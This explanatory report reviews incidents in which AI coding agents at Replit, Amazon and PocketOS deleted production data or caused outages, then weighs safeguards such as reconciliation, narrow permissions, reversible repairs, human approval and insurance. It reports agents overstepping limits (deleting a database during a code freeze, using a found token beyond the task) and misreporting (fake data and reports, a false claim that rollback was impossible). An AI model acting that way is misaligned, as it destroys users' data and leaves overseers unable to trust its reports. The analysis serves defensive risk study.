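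According to PC Gamer, the agent had first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared it since his last login. It acknowledged the deletion only when he asked whether it had deleted the data. If the deletion was still in the agent's context, the first message was a hallucination about its own history, but if the software had dropped that part of the history, the agent was guessing from what remained.

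The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports Lemkin's complaints that the Replit agent also covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Nothing published connects these fabrications to the deletion.

The agent could delete the data because the freeze was only an instruction. Lemkin later wrote that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's apps also used a single database for development and live customer data, according to a company announcement on PulseAugur. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV.

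Lemkin got his data back with a rollback, although the agent had told him he couldn't. It had said that it had destroyed every version and that the rollback function did not cover databases. Fortune (2025) says Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery.

The claim about rollback is the best-documented false statement in the case, because the outcome contradicted it. It could also have done the most lasting harm, since Lemkin might have given up on recovering data that still existed. Two weeks later Replit (2025) gave the agent direct access to the company's documentation, where it could look up answers to such questions.

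### Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent made by Amazon, whose cloud division is Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to explore their cloud costs. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the disruption lasted 13 hours.

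No evidence published so far shows that Kiro hallucinated, and nobody has said publicly what information it had or what it inferred about that environment. Engineers often delete and rebuild a faulty cloud system because the new copy starts clean. Kiro may have misidentified a production system as a test copy, or predicted that the rebuild would take minutes. It may also have interpreted the situation correctly and chosen a repair that a careful engineer would have rejected as too disruptive, which would be a bad decision without a false premise. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

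Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same access as that person. The engineers also hadn't required a second person's approval, though they normally would. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a public statement, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

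Amazon also disputed how serious the event was. It described a "brief" interruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries. It gave no duration of its own. Neither side reported any lost data, so recovery meant getting the service running again. Amazon later required peer review for access to production systems.

The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant, Q Developer. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In a later public statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the earlier incident was internal, but they don't make clear whether to count one failure or two.

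### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours. The company blamed an erroneous software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then quoted a briefing note for a meeting about recent outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC also saw internal documents and reported that Amazon had removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

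Amazon says that only one of the incidents discussed involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, by its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The false premise may have come from an outdated record. But Amazon says the tool "inferred" the advice from the wiki, so the tool may have hallucinated a conclusion that the page didn't support. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the page and the tool's answer.

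As in the Meta incident, a person made the final change, so the engineer's access mattered more than the tool's. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" on the grounds that its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own account, which says the engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. The advice helps explain why the engineer made the mistake, although weak controls may explain why it spread so far.

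Amazon doesn't say what this incident cost or whether it was the six-hour outage, so there is no basis for attributing the sales lost in that outage to an old wiki page. The company says it has fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about what changed afterwards. The newspaper reported that, under the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and that the newspaper has corrected some of its initial claims.

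### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, and it stored its data with Railway, a cloud company. On 24 April its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it deleted the production database with a single request that took nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, includes the request and the agent's later explanation, so the public record is fuller than in the other cases.

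#### The unverified assumption

The agent found login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. Crane had not asked it to delete anything. When he asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It added that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation.

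This explanation is weak evidence of what the agent believed. A model can read the commands in its history, so it may describe its actions accurately. But when asked why it chose them, it generates a plausible answer that may not match the actual cause. Training that rewards agreement may also encourage it to accept blame from an angry user.

The confession seems overstated. The agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands", but the deletion did not use git, which is a tool for tracking versions of code. The Replit agent similarly said it had destroyed "months of work" on a project that was nine days old, though Lemkin's contacts may have taken longer to collect.

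The circumstances are better evidence. The agent was working in staging, and wiping the production database would not have fixed a login problem there. A false belief about what the volume contained explains the deletion more easily than a decision to destroy live data. The agent's reasoning from just before the request would be even more useful, but Crane's post doesn't include it.

#### The broad credential

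A false belief about the volume could do harm only if the agent had permission to delete the volume. The agent got that permission from an API token, a password that lets one program give instructions to another, which it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he did not know it could also delete production data.

Crane blames Railway for offering tokens with no limits on what they can do. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. He says the company did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the token in this case covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice clear enough.

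Crane and Abdelwahab are partly talking about different limits. Crane wanted a token that could change web addresses but not delete storage. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that are limited mainly in where they work. A token restricted to staging should have blocked the deletion, but one for managing production web addresses might still have allowed it.

Railway also deleted volumes immediately when software sent the request directly, whereas customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind. A Railway employee gives the same explanation in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests after the PocketOS deletion.

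#### The missing backups

The deletion also appeared to remove the backups. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted all its backups, and the most recent other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

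Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full. Abdelwahab says the request had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. The permanent loss was much smaller than Crane had feared, although his customers still had to work without their records. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about the incident from Cursor or Anthropic, which makes Claude.

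### Was it agent error or poor access control?

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that deletions like these are "tool failures" and not really failures of the agent. He writes for Prisma, which sells database tools. Amazon defends Kiro in a similar way. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups.

Weak access controls explain why a harmful command went through, but not why an agent sent it. Guessing and weak controls both add to the expected loss. Guessing makes a false claim more likely, while a missing confirmation step, a broad token and poor backups increase the damage it does.

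At PocketOS, either a correct belief or a narrower permission could have prevented the loss. The agent would probably have left the volume alone if it had known that it held production data. If its token, which was meant for web addresses, had not also allowed it to delete the database volume, the agent would have received an error message despite its false belief. An explanation that blames only the token's permissions or only the agent's guess is therefore incomplete.

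An engineer with Kiro's access could have deleted the same environment, as Amazon says, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have been equally likely to do it. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Abdelwahab argues that agents act faster than people, are often wrong about which system is live, and tend to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. He gives no figures either, although some cloud agents in tests did make further changes on top of a failed repair.

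Amazon sells Kiro, Railway sells hosting, and Crane had contacted lawyers, so they all have something to protect. Their statements deserve more weight when they count against the speaker, as when Railway admitted that its token setup was unclear and Amazon admitted that its tool gave inaccurate advice.

### Why public reports can't yield a failure rate

The failure rate can't be calculated because none of these companies has said how many times its agents worked on production systems without causing trouble. Four failures in 1,000 runs would be a rate of 0.4%, but four in 10 million would be 0.00004%.

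The count of failures is incomplete too. The Replit and PocketOS failures became public because Lemkin and Crane posted about them, and the Amazon cases because employees talked to reporters or internal documents leaked. Other companies may have repaired similar damage without telling anyone.

The failures that become public are not typical either. The loss of a database in nine seconds is more newsworthy than an afternoon an engineer wastes on an agent's false diagnosis. An error that builds up over many small steps is also harder to recognise and describe. The lack of clear compounding in these four cases is therefore only weak evidence that compounding is rare.

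Incident databases collect such reports but have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database bases its PocketOS entry on three news reports, which add little more evidence than one would if they all rely on the same post by Crane.

Summaries of incidents can introduce errors. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that says Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although the Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed the tool to make changes. The entry also calls the event a malfunction, which neither the newspaper's sources nor Amazon established. A count of malfunctions based on such entries would therefore partly reflect the monitor's interpretations.

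A company could use its own records to calculate how often its agents cause harm. It would need to count every run in which an agent could change a production system, and record which runs caused harm and how much. To learn whether agents are more dangerous than people, it would need the same figures for engineers doing similar work with similar access.

### How the four cases compare

| Case | How well is a false premise established? | Did the error compound? |
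|---|---|---|
| Replit | Well for the false claim about rollback, but weakly for the belief that the database was already empty | Possibly. The agent made several false statements, but nobody has shown that one led to the next. The deletion did the main damage |
| Kiro | Not established by any public evidence | Not shown. The reported damage came from one decision to delete and rebuild |
| Amazon retail | Well, because Amazon says the advice was inaccurate and came from an outdated wiki | Not shown. The error passed from the tool to an engineer, but Amazon describes no later errors |
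| PocketOS | Fairly well, mainly from the circumstances | No. One deletion did the damage |

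## Which safeguards keep a false belief from becoming a loss?

Some safeguards test whether an agent's beliefs are true, while others limit the damage a false belief can do. Either kind could have saved the PocketOS database.

### One order and one deletion

A hypothetical trading agent manages a $10,000 account, which holds 60 shares of company A at $50 each and $7,000 in cash. The agent prepares an order for 60 more shares, perhaps because its own file left out the first 60 or because a news service wrongly reported that A had doubled its profit forecast.

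| Check | If the file leaves out the 60 shares | If the news is false |
|---|---|---|
| Read company A's own announcement | Misses the error | Catches it |
| Compare the file with the broker's record | Catches the error | Misses it |
| Cap any one stock at 50% of the account | Blocks the order, which would take A to 60% | Blocks this order, but would allow one for 20 shares |
| Ask the customer to approve | Works if she sees the broker's figure | Works if she checks the news herself |
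| Halt after a sudden loss | Comes too late for this order, but can stop the next | The same |

The agent may also have an outdated price. A limit order, which sets the highest price a buyer will pay, protects the agent only if the price has risen. If the limit is $51 and A now trades at $65, the broker won't buy. But if A has fallen to $30 on bad news that the agent hasn't seen, the order can fill at once.

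In the cloud example, an agent told to cut costs plans to delete a storage volume called reports-old, which it believes is an unused test copy. The volume may belong to the production system, or it may be in the test environment, as the agent thinks, but a billing program reads it on the last day of every month.

| Check | If the volume is in production | If a month-end program needs it |
|---|---|---|
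| Look for connections in the past day | Catches the error | Misses it on most days |
| Give the agent access to test systems only | Blocks the deletion | Allows it |
| Do a trial run | Helps if the output shows where the volume is | Shows nothing unusual |
| Cut off access for two days before deleting | Requests soon fail, and an engineer restores access | Misses the error on most days |
| Keep a separate backup | Limits the loss to data added since the last copy | Works if the copy still exists at the end of the month |
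| Ask an engineer to approve | Works if she checks which system the volume belongs to | Works only if she knows about the billing program |

The month-end program is the harder case because almost everything the agent could observe today is consistent with its false belief. Searching further back in the connection history would help, and so would keeping a register of who owns each volume.

### Testing the agent's beliefs

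Checking a claim against a second source helps most when that source is independent of the first. Suppose an agent misses 10% of false claims, and so does a second agent that reviews its work. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false claims get past both. If the second agent misses 60% of the false claims that the first missed, 6% get past both.

An operator can have ordinary code reconcile the agent's records with the account before every order. Comparing only the number of shares isn't enough. If the agent has already ordered 60 shares and the broker hasn't filled the order yet, the broker correctly reports that the account holds none. The code should therefore calculate

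shares the account may soon hold = shares held + open orders to buy − open orders to sell

It should also match each order in the agent's file to an order number at the broker. That comparison would have exposed the five AllPath trades that never existed.

If the figures differ, the safest response is to stop and find out why. A language model shouldn't decide whether the difference matters, because it may wrongly dismiss it. The broker's record can also be wrong or late. In the TradeTrap episode with the Apple shares, the agent's input included a line presented as the result of a reconciliation, and that line may have caused the error.

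### What does the market access rule cover?

Reconciliation is voluntary for someone who runs her own agent, but American law requires some checks on the orders the agent sends. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves) that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. The controls it requires must work automatically and before the trade, according to JD Supra.

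According to the SEC's release on the rule, brokers must design their controls to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear erroneous. They must also restrict access to authorized people and make sure their surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". Mondaq describes one limited exception, which lets a broker hand certain regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer. Neither a retail customer nor the company that built her agent can take over the controls.

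The rule therefore applies to a customer's agent only through its orders. It doesn't require the customer or the developer to check anything, and it may bind a different firm from the one whose app she uses, because some brokers pass orders to another firm. The order for company A would probably go through, because it costs $3,000, the account has $7,000, and nothing about its size or price looks wrong. The broker doesn't know that the agent has forgotten the first 60 shares.

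The rule offers more protection against a fast fault like Knight Capital's than against a slow one. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, expects firms to set limits on duplicate orders. Five identical orders within a minute might trigger such a limit, but one a day for five days probably wouldn't.

A control also needs a sensible threshold. FINRA has found firms that set limits at unreasonable levels, left some order types out of their checks, or relied on outside vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. In the example, raising the cap on one stock from 50% to 70% would let the agent's first mistaken purchase through and block only the second.

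Other duties are less settled. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA told brokers to develop procedures to address hallucinations and to watch for agents that exceed their authority, according to Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026). LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers, asks whether an agent that trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice in the legal sense. If it is, the adviser could be the developer, the broker's platform or the firm that licenses the tool. The lawyers think the SEC may have to decide this case by case.

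### What do brokers offer customers with agents?

Brokers differ much more in the limits they offer than in their liability terms. The table draws on Finder's comparison and Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*.

| Broker | Limits and approvals | Liability terms |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account; approval of each trade on by default | Customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders |
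| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts | Customer must verify the instructions and judge whether the strategy is suitable |
| SoFi, through Composer | Customer sets trading rules in advance and can test them on past data | Customer makes the final decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate account; caps on capital and trade size; list of permitted assets | Customer takes full responsibility for trading |
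| Webull | Agent connects to the main account; no separate one described | Customer must verify orders; Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated decisions |

A separate account limits the loss even if no one detects the error. If an agent keeps buying shares because it wrongly believes it holds none, it can spend only the money in that account. A cap on the size of each trade would not stop the agent, because every order could be below the cap.

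Restricting the types of order an agent can place also helps. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* limits agents to "long equities orders only", so they can buy shares and sell the ones they own but can't sell short. This prevents the more dangerous version of the phantom position, in which an agent keeps selling shares the account doesn't have. Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency, according to Finder, so agents can now make more kinds of mistakes.

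According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, though it can trade only in its own. Seeing the other accounts helps the agent judge her overall risk, but it could also lead the agent to mistake shares in her main account for shares in its own.

Some protections apply only after the agent has acted. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what her agent did. The comparison may show that the agent misread the instructions, but under the published terms she still bears the loss. According to Finder, customers remain responsible for their own trading even with Coinbase Advisor, a separate product that Coinbase has registered as an investment adviser and that requires approval before any action.

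### How can an operator limit a deletion?

Cloud operators have more ways to limit a mistake, because many changes to computer systems are reversible if someone prepares for it.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. The PocketOS token allowed too many actions and worked in too many places. However, narrow permissions also prevent an agent from making some legitimate repairs, so a person has to step in.

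**A trial run**, or dry run, shows what a command would do without carrying it out. It can reveal a misspelled name or an unexpected target, but not that the billing team will need the volume in three weeks.

**A staged change** begins with a small or reversible step. An engineer can install an update on one server out of ten and watch that server before updating the rest. Before deleting data, the engineer can cut off access to it and wait for complaints. The wait has to be longer than the gap between uses, which is a month for the billing program.

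**A separate backup** is one that the agent's own credentials can't delete. Someone also has to practise restoring it, because the agent's belief that a backup exists can also be false. If an error corrupts data instead of deleting it, backups made afterwards will contain the corruption, so the company needs to keep older copies.

### Can an agent safely undo its own repairs?

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents that detect a failure in a cloud system, diagnose it, repair it and undo unsuccessful repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. Only one agent can change the system at a time, and each attempted repair can contain at most 20 commands.

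Stratus measures how bad the system's condition is with a severity score:

severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, such as a promised response time, and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. A complete crash has infinite severity. Each attempt then follows the same steps:

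1. Stratus records the state of the system and its severity.
2. It runs the commands in its repair plan.
3. It measures the severity again.
4. If the severity is the same or lower, it keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the recorded state.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an upgrade that briefly takes a service offline. Severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11, so Stratus keeps the upgrade. If the agent installs a faulty version instead, severity rises to 30, and Stratus restores the system to its earlier state, where severity was 15.

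The Stratus paper proves that an attempted repair never leaves the system's problems more severe than before, provided that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and nobody else changes the system meanwhile. Stratus therefore rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Even with the guarantee, users still experience the period when severity is 30. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is difficult in practice, especially when a change affects something outside the system, such as an email already sent. The score also covers only what the company monitors. Deleting reports-old might trigger no alert until the end of the month, so the score alone would not make Stratus reverse it.

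#### How well did it work?

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures. Stratus solved nine, while the best competing agent solved six. They also tested Stratus with parts of its design removed.

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 1 min 13 s |
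| Retries without undoing | 3 | 20 min 22 s |
| Undoes each failed repair, then retries | 9 | 13 min 32 s |

Retrying on top of a failed repair solved only one more problem than not retrying. Because the versions used the same model on the same 13 problems, this is good evidence that failed repairs can compound, though the sample is small.

Stratus also solved nine of 18 problems in another test, ITBench, but that result is weaker evidence that it can repair real faults. In eight of the problems, restarting the failing programs cleared the simulated fault, and Stratus tended to restart them one by one. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

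The later SREGym test, by Clark and colleagues, is less favourable to Stratus, which several of them also worked on. The table compares Stratus with Claude Code, which is not designed specifically for cloud repair. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Successful repairs | Stratus | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 problems | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All 90 problems, with noise | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| 13 problems with new kinds of failure | 59.0% | 74.4% |
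| The same 13 problems, with noise | 30.8% | 76.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undoing and retrying for Stratus's high score in tests without noise. One possible reason for the drop with noise is that brief, unrelated disturbances make it harder to tell whether a repair has worked, which an agent must know before it can decide what to undo. Clark and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

An undo also can't fix a problem whose cause the agent never considers, though it can stop the agent from making the problem worse. One SREGym problem simulated a faulty disk. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code always blamed the way the application handled errors, and neither proposed checking the disk.

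Evidence from real companies is harder to judge. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, lists an agent called XiHe that assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the cause by about a quarter. For another agent, DualLane, the reported figure for "agent-induced errors" was 7.1% after more than a year of use. According to the review, all such reports come from the operators that built the agents, and nobody has independently replicated them.

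### Do people catch the errors?

There is little direct evidence on how often people notice an agent's false belief before they approve an action, and individual cases differ. AllPath's operator found the missing orders by reading the system's journal, but nobody at Knight Capital acted on 97 warning emails.

FINRA's advice to brokers suggests that one reviewer may not be enough. Some brokers use soft blocks, which hold a suspicious order until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA recommends that the employee record the reasons for releasing it and that a supervisor review those reasons separately. When a customer approves her agent's trades on a phone, no supervisor provides this second review.

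People can also start approving requests out of habit. Suppose an engineer receives 100 requests a day, reads ten of them carefully and approves the rest at a glance. If she spots 80% of the false beliefs in the requests she reads and none in the others, she catches 8% overall. If the agent asks only before the five actions that are hardest to undo, she might read all five requests and catch 80% of the false beliefs in them. The other 95 actions would depend on automatic limits.

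The content of each request to the customer matters as much as the number of requests. "Buy 60 shares of A, because the account holds none" presents the agent's belief to the customer as fact. A better request would show the broker's figure of 60 shares next to the agent's figure of zero. Ordinary software should fetch the broker's figure so that the model can't alter it.

Approval also takes time, which is expensive during an outage. It is worth waiting for if

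p × c × D > w × T

Here p is the chance that the proposed action rests on a false belief, c is the chance that the reviewer notices, and D is the damage the reviewer would prevent by noticing. The outage costs w per minute, and approval takes T minutes. Suppose p is 5%, c is 80%, and an outage costs a shop $1,000 a minute, so a ten-minute wait for approval costs $10,000. If a mistaken restart would do $100,000 of damage, review prevents $4,000 of damage on average, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent should go ahead. Review is worth the wait if the action is a deletion that would do $1 million of damage if mistaken, because it then prevents $40,000 of damage on average.

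### Stopping without waiting for the model

A halt should work even if the model is slow, unavailable or fails to detect a problem. Ordinary software can count orders, losses and mismatches with the broker's record, and block new orders when any of these exceeds a limit. Such a halt prevented most of the damage in Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes. Robinhood lets customers disconnect an agent with one tap, but that depends on somebody noticing the problem. Robinhood warns in its risk disclosure that agents' strategies may be hard to "stop in real time".

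Blocking a trading agent's new orders leaves the account with whatever it already holds. The halt should also cancel unfilled orders, since they could still add to the position. A person then has to decide whether to sell, because an automatic sale could be based on the same false data.

Stopping a cloud agent halfway can be worse than letting it finish. In the Stratus example, the agent upgrades a service by shutting down every copy, installing the new version and starting three copies. Halting the agent after the first step leaves the service offline. It is safer to let the current attempt finish before halting or to restore the recorded state.

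### Who pays when the checks fail?

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a way to compensate people for agents' mistakes. Their Agentic Risk Standard sets rules for holding and releasing money when somebody hires an agent. The team includes researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and two universities, and staff of T54, a start-up that publishes the software.

For a job such as making slides, the customer risks little more than the fee. She pays it into escrow, where a third party holds it until an evaluator confirms that the agent has delivered. If it hasn't, she gets the fee back.

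Trading needs more protection because the agent must control the customer's money before anyone can judge the result. An underwriter, which works like an insurer, can take on some of the risk of loss for a premium. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider can lose if the agent fails.

In one example, a customer wants an agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars. She puts a $2 fee in escrow and pays a $0.20 premium, and the provider puts up $1 as collateral. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays her loss up to an agreed limit. If she declines the insurance, the exchange can go ahead only after she explicitly accepts the full risk.

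None of this makes the agent's beliefs more accurate. The agent that forgot its first 60 shares would still buy 60 more, and the evaluator would see a genuine receipt for a completed order. The customer would have a strong claim if the agreement prohibited holding more than 60 shares of A. If it only required the agent to invest sensibly, her loss might look like an ordinary bad investment. An evaluator who relies on the same false news as the agent could also approve the purchase.

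The arrangement could reduce errors indirectly, since a provider that may lose its collateral has a reason to reconcile accounts and restrict orders. *Quantifying Trust* tests the standard only in a simulation. *AESP* (2026), a similar proposal for payments by agents, adds a person who approves or rejects actions the system flags for review.

Setting the premium may be the hardest part, and according to Lichtenberg, the researchers also see accurate pricing as the real bottleneck. In the currency example, a $0.20 premium would cover a total loss of the $10 about once in 50 jobs, ignoring the collateral and the underwriter's costs. To know whether that is enough, the underwriter needs a failure rate, but companies rarely publish the records needed to calculate one. The underwriter could also face hundreds of claims on the same day if one false headline misleads that many insured agents.
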